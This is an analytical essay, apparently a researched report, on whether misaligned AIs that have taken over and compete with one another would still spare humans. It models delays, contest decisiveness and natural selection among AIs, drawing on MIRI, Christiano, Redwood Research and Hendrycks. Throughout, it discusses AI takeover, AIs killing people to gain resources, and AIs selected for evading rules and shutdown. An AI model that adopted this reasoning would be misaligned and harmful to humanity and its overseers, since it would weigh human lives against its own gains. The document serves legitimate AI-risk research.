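# Whether competition among AIs would make sparing humans too costly

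## Why sparing humans looks cheap, and how rivals could change that

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. Much writing on AI risk concerns misaligned AIs powerful enough to act on their goals against human wishes. Most of these writers agree that people would then lose control of the future, but they disagree about whether people would also die. Part of that disagreement is about how much the AI would give up by keeping people alive.

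Several estimates suggest that sparing humans would require an AI to give up about a billionth, or less, of everything it could ever own. If so, even a weak preference for sparing them might be enough, though whether an AI would have such a preference, and where it might come from, is a separate dispute. These estimates assume the AI has no rivals. An AI with rivals would also have to consider how giving up those resources would affect its position among them, and the effect of sparing humans may then be very different from what the estimates suggest.

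Sparing humans means keeping the people now alive alive, whether on a preserved Earth, in shelters, or as scanned minds run on computers.

### How an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, starts from an AI that neither likes nor dislikes humans. Such an AI could burn plants and animals for their chemical energy and do whatever else it was doing a little faster. The Sun holds far more energy, but Soares argues that the AI could use both sources, and would gain from harvesting the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used. If the AI surrounded the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that catches most of the light, the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build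 another, which gives the AI a reason to remove them.

In a comment under Soares's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagrees about the main danger. He thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck the human habitat well before anyone needed to enclose the Sun, and that this threat is both more plausible and more important.

Waste heat alone shows how. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can shed more heat only by becoming hotter. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derived the warming from a simple energy balance:

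ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the starting surface temperature (288 K for the Earth), Q the waste heat per square metre, S the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A the fraction of that sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. Human industry now gives off about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, far less than the 2.7 that greenhouse gases add. Balbi and Lingam assume that a rise of about 6 K would be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. With a rise of 12 K, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals, and with a rise of about 42 K the planet begins to lose its water.

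Solving the formula for those temperatures gives roughly 20, 42 and 170 watts per square metre, or about 500, 1,000 and 4,300 times today's energy use. Those increases amount to nine, ten and twelve doublings. Nine doublings would take about three centuries at the 2% annual growth of the industrial era, but only nine years in an AI economy that doubled every year. Running everything on sunlight caught at the surface would allow fewer than two further doublings, since with perfectly black panels the extra heating falls to about 0.3 of the power used. The model describes a planet in equilibrium, so in a very fast expansion the warming would lag behind the industry that caused it. The model also leaves out resulting changes in the atmosphere, which would probably make the eventual warming worse.

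An AI that wanted to keep the Earth's surface liveable would therefore have to limit its industry there to a few hundred times present human energy use and do the rest of its expansion in space. That limit accounts for most of what the AI would lose by sparing humans. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also argues that sparing humans would slow the AI down, because it starts on Earth and could otherwise boil off the oceans to cool its computers.

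### What sparing them would cost

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources by killing humans. He thought the largest part of that gain would come from avoiding delay. Keeping the Earth liveable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", he thought, but he noted that people who expect AI to advance much faster than he does should expect a delay of hours or days.

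The share of resources lost to a delay depends on how fast the resources disappear. The expansion of space permanently carries distant galaxies out of reach, and Ord (2021) calculated the rate in *The Edges of Our Universe*. A signal sent today at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year about three of them move out of reach, and the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion. The figures below for a day, a month and five years scale that annual rate.

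| Delay before setting out | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|
| One day | about 1 part in 1.8 trillion |
| One month | about 1 part in 60 billion |
| One year | about 1 part in 5 billion |
| Five years | about 1 part in 1 billion |
| One million years | about 1 part in 5,000 |

A one-month delay falls well within Christiano's range, and it would take a five-year delay to lose a billionth of the reachable resources. These proportions hardly change if spacecraft travel at 2% of the speed of light rather than close to it. They depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that his limits may not hold if that model is badly wrong. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an informal set of estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives similar figures, with a delay probably under a month and very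 likely under a year, and a loss well below a billionth.

An AI that spared humans would also have to let sunlight reach the Earth. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving a hole for the Earth in a Dyson sphere would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, about one part in 2.2 billion. Ord counts at least 10²¹ stars still within our reach, so the loss would be negligible compared with what the AI could eventually hold. It could matter only to an AI that had not yet left the Solar System, and only late in the building of the sphere. The AI would also have to do some extra engineering. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that collectors closer to the Sun than the Earth is would normally orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap that follows the planet takes deliberate design. The collectors' infrared glow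 would also cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

An AI that spared humans would also need resources to guard against people who might fight back or build a competing AI. Soares thinks killing them is easier than watching them. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. His figure is for an AI that has already taken power. He accepts that a weak AI, still taking power, might find mass killing useful.

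None of this shows that the AI would spare humans. Yudkowsky observes that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and that Arnault does not give that sum to whoever asks. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI would still refuse to provide this energy unless it preferred living humans to every other use of it. Christiano counters that humanity readily spends more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on things most people barely care about. The two sides disagree about the AI's motives but largely agree on what share of its resources sparing humans would take.

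This estimate assumes that the AI is patient. Redwood Research notes that an AI with a strong preference for having things soon might count a month's delay as a loss of more than one part in a million, even if it had no competitors.

### Three grades of sparing

How much the AI gives up also depends on what it agrees to save. It gives up the most if it preserves the Earth, with its oceans, climate and wildlife, because that requires the limit on industry described above. Redwood Research still estimates the loss at less than a billionth of long-run resources.

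An AI would give up fewer resources by sheltering people than by keeping Earth habitable. It could boil the oceans and strip the biosphere while the survivors lived in sealed habitats with their own power and air. It would have to build the habitats and move people into them before the outside became lethal, but after that its industry could grow without having to keep the outside livable.

Scanning people's brains and running the resulting minds on computers would take the fewest resources of all the options. Redwood Research suggests about a trillionth of resources, possibly less. But nobody has the technology to do this, and many people would not accept the result as survival. Redwood counts a scan as death unless the person consented or would be content with it on reflection.

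These are guesses, and the order is more certain than the numbers. The order matters because an AI under pressure from rivals could move down the list. An AI that couldn't leave the oceans alone and remain competitive might still be able to provide shelters or keep a store of scans.

### One ruler or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this agency as one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain. A singleton may be one AI, or several AIs that have bound themselves into a union none of them can leave or defy.

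In a multipolar world, several AIs, or groups of AIs, hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. *Superintelligence 17: Multipolar scenarios*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that forecasting such a world requires information about how the agents interact, which forecasting a singleton does not. Knowing what each AI wants is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

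A reader of Soares's post complained that by writing "the AI", Soares had implicitly assumed that a single AI would dominate. Another reader thought this made little difference, because several AIs could divide the gains from dismantling the biosphere among themselves and leave humans out of the negotiation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thought several competing groups of AIs were plausible, though no more than 80% likely. He expected them to cooperate against humans much as rival colonial powers cooperated against native peoples while fighting one another. Even if AIs cooperated to take power, it would remain unclear whether they could also agree to slow down for the sake of the people they had displaced.

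Ord's table gives the loss when everyone sets out late, but an AI that delays alone can lose far more. Suppose two AIs of equal size are each doubling their industry every month, and one holds back for a month to keep the Earth habitable while the other doubles. The AI that waited now has a third of the total instead of half, and if those proportions last, it has lost a third of everything it could have expected to own. If both had delayed for a month, each would have lost one part in 60 billion. The loss from delaying alone is about 20 billion times greater, though almost nothing is lost overall, because the rival reaches the distant galaxies on time.

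For an AI on its own, faster technology makes sparing humans a smaller sacrifice because it shortens the delay required. But an AI with rivals loses more from each day of delay when everyone is growing quickly, and its total loss depends on how many doublings it misses.

How a cost changes over time matters at least as much as its size. A one-off cost is a fixed amount, such as the materials for a set of shelters, and it shrinks as a share of an AI's wealth as the AI grows. A delay is a fixed amount of lost time, which does little harm if every AI waits together but might do great harm to one that waits alone. A growth tax takes the same fraction of an AI's growth in every period, so its effect compounds. Most of the costs in the published estimates are one-off costs or delays. Leaving the Earth its sunlight is a permanent cost, but it stays the same size while the AI's income grows. An AI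 would face a growth tax only if its commitment grew along with it, for example if it had to leave some fraction of every new territory untouched.

Redwood Research names an industrial race among AIs that cannot coordinate as one of the cases in which a slight wish to spare humans would fail, provided that sparing them cost any single AI a substantial fraction of its resources. It gives such failures a combined probability of around 20%, a figure that also covers impatient AIs and AIs that simply never get round to it. Christiano rates conflict between AIs as the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Spelled out, the argument from rivalry has five premises:

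1. Several AIs of comparable power exist.
2. Sparing humans lowers something that matters in the contest between them, such as speed of growth, territory or military strength.
3. A small shortfall grows over time, or is enough to decide the outcome.
4. No agreement among the AIs removes the shortfall.
5. The AI that wants to spare humans cannot put off the payment until the contest is over.

The argument needs all of these conditions. Without a rival of comparable power, sparing humans again takes only a tiny fraction of the AI's total wealth. If sparing humans doesn't affect what decides the contest, the kind AI competes on equal terms. If its shortfall stays small, it loses only a small share, and if every AI agrees to wait the same month, the loss returns to Ord's one part in 60 billion. Whether the AI can postpone sparing humans depends heavily on the grade of sparing. People living on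 the Earth's surface need their oceans and climate during the contest, whereas stored scans could wait until it ended.

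## A race between AIs: how a short delay can lose a large share

A simple formula gives the share that an AI loses when it waits to keep the Earth habitable and its rival does not. Suppose two misaligned AIs start with equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every T months. One of them loses d months by sparing humans and then carries on at the old rate. From that point its size relative to its rival is

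r = 2^(−d/T)

and it holds r/(1 + r) of everything the two own between them.

If one of two AIs waits a month while its rival expands, its share of their combined industry depends on how fast industry doubles. The AI that waited has 48.6% of the total if industry doubles once a year, 33% if it doubles every month, and about 5% if it doubles every week. These percentages are this report's own calculations, not published estimates, and they leave out every other difference between the two AIs.

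After a one-off delay, an AI stays behind its rival by the same ratio for as long as both grow at the same rate. It loses a slightly larger fraction of its expected share when there are more competitors. With annual doubling, an AI that waited a month would lose about 3% of its expected share against one equal rival, and about 5% against nine.

### How fast an automated economy might double

The world economy now takes decades to double. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output would double roughly every year if machines did all the work. It bases this on the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, reports the same figure from the same method in its podcast *How fast is post AGI growth*, even with conservative assumptions and heavy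 regulation. The podcast's guest also argues that competition would make it hard for anyone to deliberately hold growth down.

Growth could in principle be much faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times of a week. They describe an expansion that begins with AIs directing human workers, moves on to machines that copy themselves, and ends with factories that build things atom by atom. An AI that delayed by a month might therefore lose a few per cent of its share early in such an expansion and nearly all of it later.

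Even the early loss of 3% is far more than an AI with only a faint wish to spare humans would accept. If the AI would give up at most a billionth of what it expected to own, 3% is about 30 million times too much. With annual doubling and one equal rival, it could delay for only about a tenth of a second. An AI willing to give up a thousandth could delay for about a day.

### When the race becomes a fight

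These figures apply only if the AIs keep whatever they build. If they fight, the smaller one might lose everything, so the size of the gap matters less than how reliably the larger one wins.

Economists describe such struggles with a contest function, a formula that turns the resources each side commits into its chance of winning. The version that the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study rent-seeking, the spending of resources to win favours such as a government licence, gives the smaller AI a chance of

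r^m / (1 + r^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls it a crucial determinant of the outcome. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, interpret it as a measure of noise. When m is near zero, the contest is a lottery in which effort hardly matters. As m approaches infinity, the side that commits more always wins.

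With annual doubling and a month's delay, r is 0.944. If m is 1, the AI that waited wins 48.6% of the time. If m is 20 it wins about 24% of the time, and if m is 100 it wins about 0.3% of the time. Putting the two formulas together shows why the chance drops so quickly:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 2^(m × d/T))

The harm from a delay depends on its length multiplied by m, the decisiveness of the contest. Waiting one month before a contest where m is 20 does as much harm as waiting twenty months before one where m is 1.

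| Doubling time | Delay | Share of resources (also the chance of winning at m = 1) | Chance at m = 20 | Chance at m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 day | 49.95% | 49% | 45% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 48.6% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 1 month | 1 day | 49.4% | 39% | 9% |
| 1 month | 1 month | 33% | about 1 in a million | practically nil |
| 1 week | 1 day | 47.5% | 12% | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 week | 1 month | about 5% | practically nil | practically nil |

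The number in the third column can stand for two different outcomes. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that the formula can give either the chance of taking a whole prize or the share that each side takes when they divide it. The difference matters for humans because an AI that ended up with 5% of the universe would still have many times the resources needed to spare them, provided that its 5% included the place where they lived, while an AI with a 5% chance of winning everything would most likely end up with no resources at all.

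### What makes a contest decisive

In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations of combat that show how a small lead can settle a battle. Each side destroys enemy units at a rate proportional to its own numbers. The larger side therefore loses units more slowly, so its advantage grows and its losses slow further. If the weapons are equally good, the difference between the squares of the two armies' sizes stays constant, so an army of 1,000 facing an army of 944 would wipe it out and have about 330 units left. The larger side always wins in this model, and Hirshleifer identifies it as the limiting case of Tullock's formula in which m goes to infinity.

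Contests also become more decisive when luck has many chances to average out. Suppose a war consists of separate engagements, the AI that waited has a 48.6% chance in each, and whoever wins more of them wins the war. With about a hundred engagements, its chance of winning the war is roughly 39%. With ten thousand, it is roughly 0.2%, lower than the chance at an m of 100. The calculation assumes that the engagements are independent. If one flaw in a common design could disable a whole army at once, the ten thousand engagements would effectively be a single engagement.

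Other conditions make a lead less useful. Hirshleifer expects the outcome to depend on the ratio of forces on an open battlefield where both sides have full information and weapons stay fully effective. Refuges, poor information and exhaustion give the weaker side a better chance of keeping something. Strong defences would too, if taking territory required far more resources than holding it.

Human wars have been far less decisive than those in the most alarming rows of the table. Tullock's formula best fits battle records from seventeenth-century Europe with an exponent of about 0.7, and those from the Second World War with about 3.4. At 3.4, a month's delay under annual doubling would leave an AI with a 45% chance of winning. Both estimates are rough. Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can directly observe the effort that goes into a war, so researchers usually count troops or casualties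 and miss morale, intelligence and logistics. Wars between AIs might be more decisive than human ones, since machines could follow a plan more exactly and fight in far greater numbers.

Hirshleifer has a deeper objection to the formula. It implies that a side which commits nothing loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything at all. In reality a victor has to spend effort finding and extracting the spoils, and may leave some behind. His alternative makes success depend on the difference between the forces, C₁ and C₂, instead of their ratio:

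chance or share = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C₂ − C₁)))

Here k plays the role of m. In one of his examples, the prize is worth four times as much to one side as to the other. The side that values it less commits nothing and still keeps 6.7% of it. His alternative also allows for peace. If k is low enough, committing nothing may be each side's best reply to an opponent that commits nothing, which can never happen under Tullock's formula.

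Under the alternative, though, the slower AI's chance of winning falls as two AIs double together, because the difference between their forces doubles each time while the ratio stays fixed. Suppose the faster AI has 100 units of force, the slower one has 94.4, and k is 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses. The slower AI has a 44% chance of winning if they fight at once and less than 0.1% if they fight five doublings later. This assumes that k stays the same as the forces grow, which may well be wrong, since a gap of a few units probably matters less between huge armies than between small ones.

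### Two versions of the argument

Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that moves a couple of days faster than the rest can gain a much larger share of the total. AIs at war with each other might therefore need to develop quickly or seize resources from humans to win. He ranks this danger above killings by weak AIs during the takeover and above AIs with unusual preferences, such as great impatience or a wish to turn the Earth into a datacentre. He ranks complete indifference to humans below all of these.

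His claim about a couple of days holds only if growth is very fast or the contest is very decisive. With annual doubling, an AI two days ahead of an otherwise equal rival would get 50.1% of the total. With weekly doubling it would get about 55%, a noticeable gain but hardly a much larger share. If the AIs doubled every week and then fought a war with an m of 20, the same two-day lead would give the AI that was ahead a 98% chance of taking everything. Christiano has wars in mind, so the last case is closest to his argument, but he does not say how decisive he expects them to be.

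Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's 2025 notes on takeover deaths, thinks the race matters less. He expects it to override a small desire to spare humans only if the AIs cannot coordinate and sparing humans would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources.

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs in power would have at least a small motive to spare people. He gives a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough because of the race, impatience or irrationality, but he does not estimate each separately. Combining his figures gives about a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and it would be enough. He then lowers the 20% to about 15%, because he sees perhaps a 30% chance that AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for humans. He expects a motive that strong to overcome most of the obstacles.

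Greenblatt concludes that if misaligned AIs take over, industrial expansion has about a 15% chance of causing human extinction. He raises the total to about 25% when he includes deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want people dead. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. In the discussion under the Redwood Research post, he later became more pessimistic and thought it perhaps 35% likely that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity.

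Greenblatt's figures don't support Christiano's ranking. They imply a 15% chance that an AI has no wish at all to spare anyone, and about a 13% chance (15% of 85%) that it has a small wish to do so but the wish fails. The race accounts for only part of that 13%. Christiano would rank the second case as more likely, because he finds it hard to believe that an AI would not care even slightly.

Greenblatt's condition about cost also seems stricter than necessary. The cost would have to be a substantial fraction of an AI's resources only if the AI were willing to give up a substantial fraction to spare humans. An AI willing to give up only a billionth would be deterred by any larger cost, and in an even race it would reach that cost almost immediately. Whether an AI spares humans therefore depends as much on the strength of its motive as on the severity of the race.

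### Whether the fights would last

Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects they disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain an advantage decisive enough to keep any such conflict short. If it is easy, one AI wins early and there is no long industrial race.

Sparing humans could put an AI at less of a disadvantage if the contest ended early. If one AI overpowered the others before waste heat became dangerous, after about nine doublings, the limit on industry would not have slowed it during the contest. The contest would have to end within about nine years at one doubling a year, or about nine weeks at one doubling a week.

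But a short contest can make each day matter more. If the first AI to reach some capability could disable all the others, an AI that paused for a day might lose everything to a rival only a few hours behind. It would have little reason to worry about boiling oceans, but it might see people as obstacles, or as targets whose deaths would help it win. Christiano similarly argues that grabbing resources could be crucial for a weak AI in a conflict with a peer, even if it mattered little to AIs as a whole. Soares's reply therefore removes the prolonged race but not the danger to humans from the early struggle, and he does not offer it as reassurance.

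### Whether the delay would decide the outcome

The month in these examples may be far too long or too short. In the comments on the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates that an AI would probably lose less than a month if it paused its expansion only to move people into shelters. Preserving the Earth by doing more of the growth in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one. With annual doubling, an AI that lost a year against one otherwise equal rival would end up with 33% of the total, so an AI in a close race would have a strong reason to prefer shelters to preserving the Earth.

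Faster technology shortens both the delay and the doubling time. If building shelters speeds up as much as everything else, the AI loses the same share as before. It would lose more if some steps did not speed up, and moving eight billion people without injuring them might be one such step.

Two AIs are also unlikely to be exactly equal. If the AI that spares humans starts L months ahead, its relative size becomes 2^((L − d)/T). With annual doubling, an m of 20 and a six-month lead, a one-month delay lowers the leader's chance of winning from 99.9% to 99.7%, compared with a drop from 50% to 24% in an even race. The delay changes the likely winner only when the lead is shorter than the delay. If either AI could be ahead by up to a year, with every lead equally likely, a one-month delay would reverse their order about 4% of the time.

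With a large enough lead, even an AI that wishes only very faintly to spare people could accept the delay. At an m of 20, an AI roughly three times its rival's size would lose less than a billionth of its chance of winning by waiting a month. High decisiveness therefore reduces the loss from waiting for a secure leader, while increasing it for an AI in a close race. At an m of 1, no ordinary lead is enough, because even a much larger AI would still lose a little of its share to the smaller one.

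If two AIs raced equally fast spacecraft from the same place to distant galaxies, and the first to arrive kept everything, the AI that left a month late would get nothing. But a month is only one part in 12 billion of a billion-year journey. The late AI would still arrive first if its spacecraft were faster by more than that fraction, so a tiny difference in engineering could matter more than the delay.

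Luck also weakens the effect, but perhaps not enough to protect a faint wish to spare humans. Suppose the contest were close to a pure lottery, with an m of 0.01. With annual doubling, a month's delay would lower an equal AI's chance of winning from 50% to about 49.99%. An observer couldn't detect the difference, but an AI that calculated its prospects exactly would know it was giving up about one part in 3,500 of its chance. That is far more than a billionth, though an AI willing to give up a thousandth would accept it.

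No AI could predict a real war that exactly, and when the effect is so small, it may not know whether sparing humans would hurt or help it. Hirshleifer's formula can include differences in how effectively each side uses its resources. With annual doubling, a 6% advantage in effectiveness would cancel a month's delay. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that killing fewer people would help an AI keep human allies for a time. If people still ran factories or controlled weapons during the contest, those allies could help the AI more than the month's delay would hurt it.

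## Selection among AIs and their successors: how fast a small handicap compounds

A handicap that slows an AI's growth compounds, so it may start out much smaller than the setback from a one-off delay and still put the AI further behind in the end. It could also leave no AIs that spare humans, even if no AI ever chose that result.

Suppose there are two types of AI. Payers spend part of their income on humans in every period, while non-payers reinvest everything in growth. Both types build machines and copies of themselves, but non-payers build slightly more. Given enough time, non-payers will own nearly everything, even if they never attack a payer and have nothing against humans. This is natural selection, which occurs whenever things multiply at different rates and pass on whatever causes the difference.

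A stronger wish to spare humans could make an AI accept its losses in a race, but it would not stop selection. Even AIs willing to accept any loss to spare humans could dwindle to a negligible share.

### A handicap in every generation

Call one round of earning and reinvesting a generation. If non-payers multiply their holdings by W in a generation, payers multiply theirs by W(1 − s). Here s is the selection coefficient, the fraction by which the payers' growth falls short. If both types start level, W cancels out, and after n generations the ratio of the payers' holdings to the non-payers' is

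(1 − s)^n ≈ e^(−sn)

If AIs that spare humans leave a small fraction s fewer successors per generation than AIs that don't, the ratio of the first group to the second halves every 0.69/s generations. That takes 69 generations if s is 1%, and about 690 million if s is one billionth.

Growth may end before that many generations have passed. The table counts each doubling as one generation. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. An economy that started at today's energy use would need only about 44 doublings to reach the Sun's output. Ord's 10²¹ reachable stars would add about 70 more, so the finite size of the reachable universe limits how far a small handicap can compound.

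| Handicap per generation (s) | Generations until the ratio halves | Ratio after 44 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 1% |
| 1% | 69 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 690 | 96% |
| One millionth | 690,000 | 99.996% |
| One billionth | 690 million | 99.999996% |

With an s of one billionth, AIs that accepted the handicap and began with half of everything would still own almost exactly half when the growth ended, having lost about 22 billionths of their expected share. An AI that refused to give up more than one billionth would reject even that loss, although selection would have almost no effect on the share of the AIs that accepted it.

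Even with an s of 10%, payers who still controlled the Earth could easily afford to support the people now alive.

The handicap could stay this large only if sparing humans slowed the AI's growth at every doubling. If an AI left a tenth of all new territory untouched, it would grow by a factor of 1.9 whenever a rival doubled, a handicap (s) of 5%. If the two started at the same size, the AI would be about a tenth of the rival's size after the rival had doubled 44 times.

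### Why a fixed payment does less harm

Keeping the people now alive is closer to a fixed payment. Suppose an AI starts with holdings K, pays a fixed amount c at the start of every period, and doubles whatever is left. After n periods it has 2^n × K − 2c(2^n − 1), while a rival that paid nothing has 2^n × K. The fraction it has lost is

2(c/K)(1 − 2^(−n))

The total loss never exceeds 2c/K of the AI's eventual holdings, however long the payments continue. The first payment reduces those holdings by a fraction c/K. Each later payment reduces them by half as much as the one before, because the AI roughly doubles in size between payments. The first ten payments account for 99.9% of the total loss.

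Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about 4% of present human energy use. As a rough example, an AI that began with an economy the size of today's and set aside that much energy in every period would lose at most 8% relative to its rival. If its economy had already doubled ten times before it began setting energy aside, it would lose at most 0.008%. If it instead gave up 4% of its holdings in every period, it would have 17% of its rival's size after 44 doublings. Growing food takes much more energy than the food contains, so the AI would really have to set aside more than 800 gigawatts, but its loss would be bounded in the same way.

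The bound depends on fast growth. If holdings multiply by g in each period instead of doubling, the largest possible loss is (c/K) × g/(g − 1). At 2% growth per period, that is 51 times the share given up in the first period, so an AI that gave up 1% of its initial holdings each period could lose about half of what it would otherwise have had. If holdings don't grow, the loss has no bound.

### When growth stops

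The argument from selection is therefore strongest when AIs have already claimed all the energy and territory they can reach. Machines still wear out, and the types of AI with more resources left over build more of the replacements. Total holdings stay constant, but they gradually pass from the types that give up resources to spare humans to those that don't.

Suppose sparing humans puts an AI at a constant disadvantage, s, of one billionth per generation, and a generation lasts one year. If AIs that spare humans started with the same resources as those that don't, they would have 37% as much after a billion years and about 0.005% as much after ten billion.

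A fixed payment does more harm than a steady tax, because it takes a growing fraction of the payer's income as that income shrinks. If c is now the payment as a fraction of all the AIs' combined income, the non-payers' share grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c) in each generation. If they start with half, they own everything after 0.69/c generations. If the payment were only the Earth's sunlight, which MIRI put at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, and the AIs were confined to the Solar System, the non-payers would take about 1.5 billion generations to squeeze out the payers. That is 1.5 billion years if machines last a year and about 4 million years if they last a day.

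This outcome also requires territory to pass from one AI to another. If every AI kept its own region and replaced only its own machines, an AI that spared humans would have slightly fewer resources to use in each generation but would hold the same region forever. Replacement favours AIs that don't spare humans only if their extra resources let them take over places once held by AIs that do.

### When luck matters more than selection

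Some types also spread or vanish by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most genetic differences within and between species have no effect on fitness and owe their frequency to mutation and chance. *Molecular Population Genetics*, a review of the field, describes how Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in the 1970s to include variants that slightly help or harm their carriers. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, such variants behave as if they had no effect when s is smaller than 1/N.

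Here N is the effective population, the number of independently reproducing individuals that would produce as much random change as the real population does. It is typically much lower than the headcount.

For a population that reproduces by copying, a standard formula gives the chance that payers who start as half the population will eventually make up all of it:

1 / (1 + e^(Ns))

If AIs that spare humans have a handicap (s) of one billionth and the effective population (N) is 100 million, they have a 47.5% chance of eventually replacing the others, close to the 50% they would have with no handicap. Their chance falls to 27% with a population of one billion and to about 1 in 22,000 with ten billion. Drift takes roughly N generations to eliminate one of the two groups, so over 44 doublings neither drift nor a handicap this small would make much difference.

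The right value of N for AIs is unclear. If a dozen AIs each ran billions of machines, and one bad decision could ruin an AI and all its machines, N would be closer to twelve than to billions. A handicap would then have to reach roughly 8% before it mattered more than luck. If the machines succeeded or failed independently, luck would average out and much smaller handicaps would matter.

Humans can't rely on luck to protect them, though. *Using equilibrium frequencies in models of sequence evolution* notes that even slightly harmful mutations can take over a population, but are less likely to than neutral ones. A neutral type that starts as one individual in ten has a one-in-ten chance of taking over. If only one of ten equal AIs spared humans, drift alone would eventually eliminate that AI nine times out of ten.

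### How well markets remove costly habits

Milton Friedman made a similar argument about firms in 1953. He suggested that competition removes firms that do not behave as if they were maximising profit, so economists may as well assume that all firms maximise it. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) separate two questions that this argument combines: whether markets favour profit-maximising firms, and whether a model that tracks the changing population of firms gives the same predictions as one that assumes every firm maximises profit. The second question matters because selection takes time and can act only on the types of firm that exist.

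Selection can be very slow in financial markets. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, modelled an economy in which some investors are wrong about its average growth rate. Each investor has a survival index that depends on the accuracy of their beliefs, their patience and their aversion to risk. Only the investor with the lowest index survives in the long run. If investors differ only in their beliefs, those who are wrong eventually disappear, but when Yan calibrated the model, this process was "excessively slow".

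Yan also found that slight differences in preferences could reverse the result, so that an investor whose beliefs were persistently and substantially wrong could still come to dominate the market. The question remains even when every participant is rational. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys research on markets in which all traders maximise expected utility but differ from one another.

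For AIs, s therefore has to include every difference that affects growth. An AI that spent a billionth of its income on humans but wasted a millionth less than its rivals would outgrow them. Spending on humans would decide the outcome only after competition had removed all the larger differences between the AIs, which it might eventually do, since AIs can copy each other's better methods.

### Hendrycks's argument that AIs will evolve

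*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, makes the best-known case that natural selection will shape AIs. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates.

Hendrycks expects AIs to meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies, armies and private users will want AIs for different purposes, so there will be many kinds. New AIs will resemble old ones because developers adapt existing systems, reuse their training data and imitate successful rivals. Some AIs will spread further than others because they are more useful, seem more useful, or are harder to switch off.

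He argues that this process will favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. In one of his examples, some companies tell their AIs never to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The AIs given the looser rule have more options and will generally do better, so more companies adopt them.

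Hendrycks also thinks that the mechanisms that produce altruism in nature might lead AIs to cooperate with each other while leaving humans out. Animals help others that may return the favour, but humans would have little to offer AIs far more capable than themselves. Animals also help relatives, and AIs would be much more closely related to one another than to people. Groups that include humans would lose to groups made up only of AIs.

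Most of the handicaps in Hendrycks's examples are large. An AI that obeys the law gives up profitable opportunities, and a company that keeps people in charge has to wait for them. He estimates that AIs could think a million times faster than humans, so each second a person spent thinking would be like 11 days to the AI. But an AI can keep people alive without obeying them, employing them or waiting for their decisions. His argument therefore gives a stronger reason to expect people to lose control than to expect AIs already in control to stop sparing humans.

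A payment to humans compounds only as fast as AIs turn their income into new machines and territory, which may be far slower than they revise their software. Hendrycks suggests that AIs might modify themselves thousands of times an hour, and that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. If a billion generations passed, an s of one billionth would cut payers to 37% of their rivals' size within that lifetime. But payers don't fall further behind each time they rewrite their code, so selection may take much longer than that.

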